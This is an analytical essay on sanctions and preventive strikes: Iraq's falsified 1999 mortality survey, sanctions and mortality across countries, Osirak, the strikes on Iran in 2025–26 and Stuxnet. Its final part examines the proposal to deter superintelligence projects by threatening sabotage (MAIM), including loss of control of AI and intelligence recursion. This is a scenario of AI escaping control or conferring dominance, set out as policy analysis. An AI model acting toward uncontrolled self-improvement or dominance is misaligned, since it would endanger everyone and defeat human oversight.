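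After the invasion, researchers carried out three more large surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011. All three put child mortality in 1995–2000 at about 40 per 1,000, and none showed more than a slight rise in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Iraqi officials rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted, either by pressing the interviewers or by altering the data afterwards. Opponents of sanctions used the false 1999 figure, and in 2010 Tony Blair cited it to defend the invasion, claiming that removing Saddam had cut child mortality from 130 to 40.

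The later surveys have weaknesses too. The organisers of the 2004 survey interviewed every household again because they thought mothers were leaving out so many deaths. The Volcker inquiry's experts suspected fraud in the 1999 data but largely dismissed the 2004 results. They put child mortality in 1990 at about 85 per 1,000 and estimated up to 68,000 additional deaths in 1991–95.

Under-reporting could explain why the later rates are low, but not why the jump is missing. Mothers tend to leave out older deaths more than recent ones, which would make mortality appear to rise. To hide a doubling in 1991, they would have had to forget deaths from the 1990s while remembering those from the 1980s. The case for manipulation is therefore strong, although nobody has produced an order to falsify the survey.

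The sanctions may still have killed a substantial number of children. Child mortality fell much more slowly in Iraq than in neighbouring countries, and the surveys can't show how far it would have fallen without the embargo. Dyson and Cetorelli call sanctions a very small part of the disasters that Saddam brought on Iraq, but that is a historical judgement that goes beyond the survey data. The rise in stunting also suggests harm. Surveys of stunting in government-held areas depended on official cooperation too, but a government trying to exaggerate the suffering had little reason to report the later improvement.

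The error spread into academic work. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) found that four of the core studies in its review relied on surveys later implicated in fraud. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* reports another estimate, of between 380,000 and 480,000 child deaths in 1991–98, with 95 per cent certainty. That range accounts for sampling error but not for fabricated answers.

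### Sanctions and mortality in 152 countries

Studies of many countries depend less on any one government's data. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, published in The Lancet Global Health, covered 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. For each age group, they estimated an equation of this form:

ln(m_it) = βS_it + γX_it + α_i + δ_t + ε_it

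Here m_it is the death rate in country i in year t, and S_it is 1 if the country was under sanctions and 0 otherwise. X_it stands for measured conditions such as income, war and democracy, α_i for lasting features of the country, δ_t for worldwide changes in that year and ε_it for the error term. The coefficient β measures the change in mortality associated with sanctions. For children under five, β was 0.084, a rise of nearly 9 per cent in the death rate. The economists estimate that unilateral sanctions, those the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN, caused about 564,000 deaths a year in 2012–21, with a 95 per cent range of 368,000 to 761,000. They compare this with estimates of about half a million deaths a year from war.

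Such results are hard to interpret because governments impose sanctions on countries that have had a coup, started a war or begun killing opponents, and more people might have died there even without sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, and they found no significant rise in mortality before sanctions began. These checks are useful, but they would miss a crisis that started in the same year as the sanctions and raised mortality in ways nobody measured. Rodríguez and colleagues also used countries' UN votes to isolate sanctions that stemmed from foreign-policy disagreements with the West. This method works only if governments that vote against the West do not run their health systems or economies worse for other reasons.

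The estimated death toll is less certain than the finding that economic sanctions can kill, because it comes from applying average effects to very different measures. A country counts as sanctioned whether it faces a near-total embargo or a narrow financial restriction.

The study found no significant effect for UN sanctions, although the embargo on Iraq was one of the harshest ever imposed. Its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect, and most recent UN sanctions have been much narrower than that embargo. By contrast, *Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) estimated that UN sanctions shorten life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years and American sanctions by 0.4 to 0.5 years. Both studies indicate that sanctions can cause deaths, but they differ on whose sanctions do more harm.

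### Repression and the strength of rulers

Iraq's rulers had a private income and controlled the food supply. Sanctions may also strengthen governments against their own people in other countries. Peksen (2009), in *Better or Worse?*, compared countries between 1981 and 2000 and found more torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and state killings under sanctions, especially extensive ones. Wood (2008), in *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation*, explains a similar result by arguing that sanctions threaten rulers, who then use force to suppress discontent and save what money they have for their core supporters.

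Repression is also one of the main reasons for imposing sanctions, so it may be a cause of sanctions rather than a result. When Gutmann and his co-authors modelled how the United States chooses its targets, in *Precision-guided or blunt?* (2020), they no longer found that sanctions worsened political or basic human rights. The evidence that sanctions make repression worse is therefore weaker than the simple comparisons suggest. Iraq can't show which explanation is right, because Saddam was already a brutal dictator in 1990.

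### How often sanctions succeed

The harm might be acceptable if sanctions usually worked. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott examined 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, about 35 per cent. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target had met the demands, and from 1 to 4 on how much sanctions had contributed. A case counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9.

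Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five of the 40 claimed successes, a success rate of about 4 per cent across all the cases studied. He judged that force or the threat of it had decided 18 of the 40, that the target had not given way in eight, that six were trade disputes rather than sanctions for political ends, and that three were impossible to determine.

Most of the gap comes from how each side defines success. Someone who gave Iraq's disarmament a 4 and the sanctions' contribution a 3 would get 12 by multiplying them, a clear success. The same case would fail Pape's standard, because the 1991 war and the threat of more bombing could also explain the disarmament. His test suits a government that wants to know whether sanctions can replace force, but it doesn't count making other pressure more effective as a success for sanctions.

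Selection bias also affects both counts. If a government gives way to the threat of sanctions, none are imposed and the success may go uncounted. The recorded cases then include too many stubborn targets, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are. On the other hand, governments may choose sanctions when they expect an easy win and use force for harder demands. The average success rate would then be a poor guide to how well sanctions would work against a determined opponent.

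### Targeted sanctions

Defenders of sanctions reply that Iraq was an extreme case and that the UN learned from it. In May 2002 the Security Council began to let most civilian goods into Iraq without the 661 Committee's approval, while still closely reviewing a list of items with possible military uses, but the invasion came before the effects of this change were clear. Elsewhere the Council had already turned to targeted sanctions, such as arms embargoes, travel bans and freezes on the assets of named people, some of whom at first had no independent way to appeal.

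The Lancet study offers some support for this approach. Economic sanctions were associated with higher mortality in at least six of the seven age groups, non-economic sanctions in four, and arms embargoes in only two. The link between arms embargoes and mortality is surprising, since a ban on weapons should not deprive anyone of food or medicine. It may reflect the wars that prompted the embargoes or other sanctions imposed at the same time. When Rodríguez and colleagues tested arms embargoes and other sanctions together, the other sanctions accounted for more of the effect.

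Narrow measures seldom change a government's policy, however. Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho (2016), in *Targeted Sanctions*, judged that such UN measures made their targets change course in about 10 per cent of episodes and limited what they could do in a little over a quarter. The second figure matters more when the aim is to keep weapons or materials out of a country, because that can be done without its rulers' agreement.

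Some sanctions also affect people other than their intended targets. A freeze on a central bank's assets can stop a whole country from paying for imports, and banks may refuse legal payments for medicine because they fear a fine. Suspending aid can harm the population as well as the government. Stanford University (2025) reports that aid sanctions lasting five years or more can undo 64 per cent of a poor country's progress in reducing maternal deaths and 26 per cent of its progress in reducing deaths of children under five.

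## Military strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor outside Baghdad to try to end Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for the same purpose in June 2025 and again in 2026. Such attacks are called preventive when they come long before a threat is imminent. They may stop or delay a programme, but they may also drive it into hiding and make the target's rulers more determined to have a bomb.

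A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reactors are hard to hide. States usually enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which can fit in a tunnel.

### The raid on Osirak

France agreed to sell Iraq the reactor in 1975. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", so Israel had reason to worry. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, damaging the reactor's cores. Israel's air raid two years later took less than two minutes and wrecked the reactor before it had started up.

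American and Israeli politicians have often said that the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb in the 1991 war over Kuwait. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, thought the raid had only delayed Saddam's pursuit of a bomb, but that it was "just enough of a delay to prevent him from ever acquiring one", because the sanctions and inspections that followed the 1991 war stopped the programme for good.

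Reiter checked this claim against technical estimates and the memoirs of Iraqi scientists in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Experts disagreed widely about how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The last column of the table below shows how long the reactor would have taken, under each estimate, to make 5 kilograms, the least that even a very advanced bomb would need.

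| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium without anyone noticing. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors were due every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have withheld.

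Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could black out the cameras or invent reasons to keep inspectors away. Iraq had shut them out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid on the site, but some French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq might have fooled the inspectors for a while, but it would still have depended on France for fuel. France was developing a less enriched fuel that was much worse for making plutonium, and after the Israeli raid it decided to supply only that fuel to any rebuilt reactor.

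### The secret programme that followed

Before the raid, Iraq had no separate organisation, staff or budget for building a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, and that a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. It describes the effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the same scholar, reports that Iraq had wanted the reactor mainly to gain know-how that it could later use in a reactor free of inspections.

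Reiter's history fits this account. Saddam imprisoned Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back and told him Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

Those figures are rough, and the raid can't explain all of the growth. Iraq had been considering a bomb since 1971 because it feared Israel's. Its interest grew after the 1979 revolution in Iran, and the two countries had been at war since 1980. Some of the witnesses are also unreliable. Khidhir Hamza, the Iraqi scientist who gave the most detailed account of the programme, said that Saddam had ordered a bomb as early as December 1979, but a former weapons inspector who once wrote with him came to think he exaggerated his experiences. If Hamza was right about the order, the raid expanded a weapons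 effort that Saddam had already begun.

There is firmer evidence that the programme went into hiding. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections. He argued, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, which made Iraq look harmless. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to scatter their factories and hide the heat they gave off.

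This concealment weakened the next attack. When the US-led alliance began bombing Iraq in January 1991, it had two nuclear sites on its target list. UN inspectors later found more than 20.

### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

The raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which Braut-Hegghammer considers a harder and slower route. Tamsett argues that this switch caused the delay, since the country struggled with enrichment throughout the 1980s and had no bomb by 1991. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected enough uranium for a single bomb by 1993 or 1994.

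Reiter replies that inspectors and the French would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. Iraq also had not solved several bomb-design problems that it would have faced with either plutonium or uranium, such as shaping the explosives that squeeze the core. Poor management and a bad choice of technology, neither of them caused by Israel, also held the programme back.

US officials already disagreed in the 1980s about the raid's effects. In August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch thought the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have made it more eager for a nuclear weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), called the raid a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-term ambitions.

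The claim that the raid saved the alliance from a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991 is weak. Unsolved problems with the bomb's design alone make an Iraqi bomb by then unlikely, and without the raid fewer people would probably have been working on them. It is harder to say whether Iraq was closer to a bomb in 1990 than it would have been without the raid. Inspectors who kept Iraq from misusing Osirak might in time have pushed it into the same secret work. Reiter accepts that possibility but thinks the raid made Iraq turn to secret work sooner.

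### Sixteen attacks compared

One raid is a poor basis for a general rule. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether the attacks delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. They counted only attacks that states carried out to cause such a delay, and separated peacetime attacks from those made during a war between the attacker and the target.

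The peacetime attacks, which include Osirak and Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor site in Syria, delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombers often missed or their commanders didn't know where the important sites were. Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

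These results count against the view that strikes usually speed a programme up. But the comparison covers only delay, and a delayed programme can still end up larger and better hidden, as Iraq's did. There are also very few peacetime cases, and governments may attack only when they expect to succeed.

In a 2011 policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer hypothesised that whether a strike backfires depends on how developed the target country's nuclear industry is. A country with little nuclear industry may find it too expensive to start again, particularly if foreign suppliers become wary. A country that can already produce its own bomb material has the experts to rebuild, and its leaders have more invested in the programme. For a country between these two stages, a strike could either slow the programme or speed it up. Braut-Hegghammer placed Iran among the countries where an attack was most likely to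 speed up the programme, because Iran could already enrich uranium but its leaders had apparently not agreed to build a weapon.

### Stuxnet

Iran's enemies sabotaged its nuclear programme before they bombed it. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It changed their speed while showing operators normal readings. Around the turn of 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. It replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing.

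The Stuxnet worm probably delayed Iran's nuclear programme only slightly, but it killed nobody and left the IAEA's inspectors in place. Outsiders know how many centrifuges Iran removed because the inspectors were visiting the plant at Natanz and counting them. However, the worm spread beyond Natanz to tens of thousands of computers whose owners had nothing to do with the dispute.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

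Israel began bombing Iran's military and nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting, which ended two days later, killed 1,060 people in Iran, according to the Iranian government, and 33 in Israel. The American strikes caused no known deaths.

Estimates of the damage differ. President Trump declared the programme "obliterated", while US officials spoke of a delay of around two years. A leaked report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the delay at a few months. Iran first called the damage superficial, then serious. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in November 2025 that the strikes had delayed Iran "considerably" but that it could rebuild what it had lost, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

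Some of the disagreement may be about whether to count the time Iran would need to rebuild its plants or the time it would need to make a bomb. Iran would need years to replace two large enrichment plants, but it might need only months to make a bomb in a small hidden plant if it still had its enriched uranium and some spare centrifuges. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day the war began. A weapon typically uses uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and Iran had already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level. In theory the stockpile was enough for about ten bombs. However, the IAEA had seen no sign of a systematic effort to build one.

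The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the attack that Trump said had obliterated its nuclear programme. He has said the purpose of the new attack was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were again among the targets. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but talks that summer did not bring the inspectors back.

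### Uranium that nobody can find

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. Iran then shut the agency's inspectors out of the bombed sites. In November 2026 the agency still could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble. Iran may also have moved it, and the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it from peaceful use. Inspectors visited the nuclear power station at Bushehr in September 2026, but no other site.

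One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels at Isfahan but don't know its exact location or condition.

Iran refuses access, arguing that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. It also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' findings as legal cover for strikes, and both the 2025 and 2026 attacks did follow IAEA findings. In November the United States offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran said this might tempt inspectors to spy, much as Iraq had complained about UNSCOM. But Iran also gains from the secrecy. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council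 in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years.

### Deeper tunnels and the treaty

Iran is also building underground. Satellite images show more construction in 2026 at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, than in any earlier year (Bermudez 2026, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*). The 2025 bombing may have sped up the work, but Iran had begun it years earlier, after saboteurs wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020.

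The mountain's contents are disputed. Yeung (2026) reports in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* that Israel believes Iran has stored advanced centrifuges and part of its enriched uranium there. Ben-Yishai (2026) writes in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges moving in since autumn 2025. Bermudez's think tank, CSIS, could neither confirm nor deny this from its images, according to Hindustan Times' *Construction of new underground facility underway near Iran's Isfahan, satellite images show*.

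In December 2025 Iran started another large complex inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* reports that analysts don't know its purpose and have found no proof of a nuclear link. It may be for missiles. Inspectors could settle such questions by going in. Without them, Israel and the United States must rely on satellite pictures and spies to decide whether to attack. Even if they were sure about Pickaxe Mountain, Ben-Yishai thinks the United States would have to replenish its stock of bunker-busting bombs and plan a strike accurate to within metres before attacking it.

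Iran remains in the NPT, but its politicians are openly discussing leaving. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of defence policy and treaty membership. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's security committee, said on 23 November that parliament would urgently pass a bill once Iran's leadership decided to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

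Iran's threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be a bargaining move and is weak evidence that it has decided to build a bomb. Leaving would change little in practice while inspectors are shut out of nearly every site. But it would end Iran's legal duty to let them return, and other governments would probably read it as a decision to build a bomb.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders of preventive strikes don't need to show that bombs can end a programme. A delay gives time for a war, a revolution or an agreement to end it. Suppose a country needs T years to build a bomb. Let q be the chance that its rulers decide to build one, and r the chance in any year that some outside event ends the programme. The chance that they get a bomb is

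q × (1 − r)^T

An attack that adds d years but raises the rulers' willingness from q to q′ lowers that chance only if

q′/q < 1/(1 − r)^d

If r is 5 per cent, to take an illustrative figure, a ten-year delay is worth having unless the attack raises q by more than 67 per cent, say from 40 per cent to above 67 per cent. A rise of 11 per cent cancels the gain from a two-year delay, and a rise of just over 1 per cent cancels the gain from a three-month delay. The June 2025 strikes could therefore still have helped if US officials were right about the delay, even if the strikes made Iran's leaders somewhat more willing to build a bomb, but if the leaked Pentagon report was right, almost any increase in that willingness would have made them counterproductive.

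The calculation treats r as fixed, although an attack could change it by toppling the rulers or rallying the country behind them. It also leaves out the people killed and the possibility of further strikes. Repeated strikes could in principle extend the delay, but each gives the target a reason to build deeper underground and admit fewer inspectors, so the next may achieve less.

Later events have sometimes made a delay permanent. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, and Islamic State fighters overran that part of the country in 2014. They might have captured the reactor if it had still been running. Iraq's programme ended because Saddam decided to invade Kuwait, which led to the 1991 war and the inspections. Nobody in 1981 could have planned on the invasion, and without it Iraq might have had enough enriched uranium for a bomb by the mid-1990s.

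Strikes may also affect other countries. After the June 2025 strikes, the security strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that leaders everywhere must now expect a secret weapons programme to bring an American attack. *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, the article in The Hill that quotes him, rejects the idea that bombing is a promising form of arms control. The threat of attack might well deter a government that has only begun to consider a bomb, but one that is further along could conclude that finishing a bomb would protect it, since North Korea tested its first in 2006 and has not had its nuclear sites bombed.

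## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that could bring its owner lasting military dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set it out in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would instead act before the rival project succeeded. MAIM is therefore more like the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, a comparison that Hendrycks and Khoja draw in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

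### Why a state might attack

The argument starts from the possibility of an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's term for AI systems carrying out all the research on their own successors. In their illustration, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researchers but works 100 times as fast. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, the developer would complete a decade of research in a year. It might then reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, while its rivals were still months behind.

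A state that controlled such a system could develop weapons that neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Other governments thus have reason to fear the project whether or not the state keeps control of the system.

The threat of sabotage can deter a project only if rivals can see the project, can disable it, and would rather attack than wait. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think all three conditions hold. They expect a nuclear power to accept almost any risk to avoid permanent domination. Projects are hard to hide because frontier developers need enormous data centres, and most developers guard their secrets poorly. No state can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several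 hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

If every government understands that others will sabotage its AI project, none gains by starting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a stalemate that delays superintelligence and gives states time to agree on a safer way to develop it.

### Measures to keep the stand-off stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several precautions. States should agree in advance on the steps between spying and open attack, so that nobody mistakes the sabotage of one data centre for the start of a general war. They should build large AI data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. They should get better at cyber sabotage so that they do not have to use bombs. They should also keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, whom threats might not deter.

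Inspections would help a state tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. Human inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems could one day examine a site and report only whether it complies. They also mention joint off-switches.

The most unusual recommendation is that states leave their AI projects open to attack. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. By the same logic, a government that buries its data centres may appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

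### A description or a recommendation?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM partly as a fact. They write that it "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in" and call it the default. On this view, the danger of sabotage already exists, and their proposals only make it safer. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction of what states will do or advice to do it. A defender of MAIM, commenting under their article, conceded that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. In the commenter's version, states already have the means and the motive to cripple each other's AI projects, and should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes.

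The first half of that claim is plausible, but a state can have the means to attack without deterring anyone. Most governments still regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. By early December 2026, no state was publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier project to prevent superintelligence, and no developer was publicly known to have held back for fear of sabotage. Some sabotage may have gone unnoticed, but secret attacks cannot create the shared understanding that MAIM needs. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will change as the stakes become clear, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their reply is a forecast, which implies that the deterrent is not yet in place.

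Who is responsible for the side effects depends partly on whether states would threaten sabotage without the proposal. If they would, the proposal can be judged by how much its precautions help. If they would not, officials who prepare for sabotage because an influential paper called it inevitable are helping to create the danger.

### Watching a rival's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot observe each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a new algorithm can matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph it. When DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised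 them. American spies would have to follow many Chinese laboratories at once, and the Chinese government helps those laboratories keep secrets. Spying can also look like theft, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that the threat of attack would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. The threat could also make governments less willing to accept inspections, as the bombing of Iran did with nuclear inspections, because a state that fears sabotage has more to lose by revealing where its computers are.

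Wildeford and Delaney add that states would not know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a developer can improve AI in small steps without crossing an obvious line. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the US power grid.

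The comparison with the grid is weak because everyone notices a national blackout. But a company can hand research over to AI gradually, and outsiders would struggle to tell when its human staff had stopped making the important decisions. The absence of an attack also doesn't prove that the threat prevented one. A vague line could still discourage the most blatant projects, such as a government programme that openly aimed to dominate the world through superintelligence.

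### When a false alarm makes attack look rational

Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. A simple calculation shows how reasonable leaders could attack in such a case. Let p be the chance that the rival is really making a bid for dominance, s the chance that an attack would stop it, L the loss from being dominated, and A the expected cost of attacking, including any retaliation. If a real bid would otherwise succeed, attacking looks better than waiting when

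p × s × L > A

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders first put the chance of a real bid at 5 per cent. Their spies then report a huge purchase of chips. They would expect such a report in 80 per cent of cases if the bid were real and in 20 per cent if it were not. Bayes' rule gives the new chance:

p = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

The odds are nearly five to one that the alarm is false. But if L is 100, A is 10 and s is 0.7, the left side of the inequality is about 12, so the leaders attack.

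The result depends heavily on how bad they think domination would be. With these numbers they attack whenever p is above 14 per cent. If they think domination would be three times as bad, with L at 300, the threshold falls below 5 per cent, and they would attack before their spies had reported anything. Hendrycks and Khoja recognise this kind of danger, and think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

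If inspections gave the leaders better information and cut the false-alarm rate from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the overall chance of a needless attack would fall from 19 per cent to just under 5 per cent. When the leaders attacked, they would be right nearly half the time.

The calculation leaves out the option of checking the report first. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks leaders might have little time for this, because a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this taking months or years, which would leave time for further spying, a protest or a minor act of sabotage as a warning. If Abecassis is right, each side may also fear that the other is about to attack on a false alarm, and decide to attack first.

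### Would sabotage stop the project?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack would do lasting damage. A developer could rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere, and future methods may let it spread the work over many small sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier training currently needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years, so a developer could not quickly replace what it lost.

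This reply is strong for now but may weaken. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves foresee a time when AI development needs less computing power and less centralisation. The commenter who defended MAIM suggested that states might then agree to keep their computers at a few large sites anyway. States would have to trust their rivals a good deal to agree to this, but MAIM is meant for states that do not trust each other.

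Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a sharper objection. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. If the two losses are equal, the state may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. The threat therefore deters only if defying it would leave the state worse off than complying.

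Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods. A state would also probably lose less by giving up a recursion than by having its data centres wrecked, because it could go on using them for medicine, business and ordinary military work. So the threat can work against a state with valuable AI services to protect, provided that its rivals would leave those services alone if it gave up the recursion.

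### The risk of retaliation

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most important technology may provoke a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that nuclear war was a greater risk than domination by an American superintelligence. If so, their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

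According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the attacker only has to disable the project. This distinguishes MAIM from MAD, but the attacker would still fear what its victim might do next. Their own example of the power grid weakens their argument, because if a vague nuclear threat has protected American infrastructure from cyberattack, it could protect American data centres too.

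An attacker might avoid retaliation by making sabotage look like an accident, but this would give its rivals no warning, because a developer that blames a failed training run on faulty equipment has no reason to change course. Fear of retaliation makes MAIM safer but also weaker. In the earlier example, raising the attacker's expected loss from 10 to 15 would prevent the needless attack, since the left side is only 12, but it would also prevent an attack in the cases where the bid was real.

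### Data centres under fire in 2026

Iran has attacked data centres, though for reasons other than deterring AI projects. On 1 March 2026 its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the sites supported enemy intelligence work.

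The main victims were civilians. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* describes how people in the Emirates could not pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances. Foreign workers, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, lost their main way of handling money. Amazon concluded in September that it could not recover data stored only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies.

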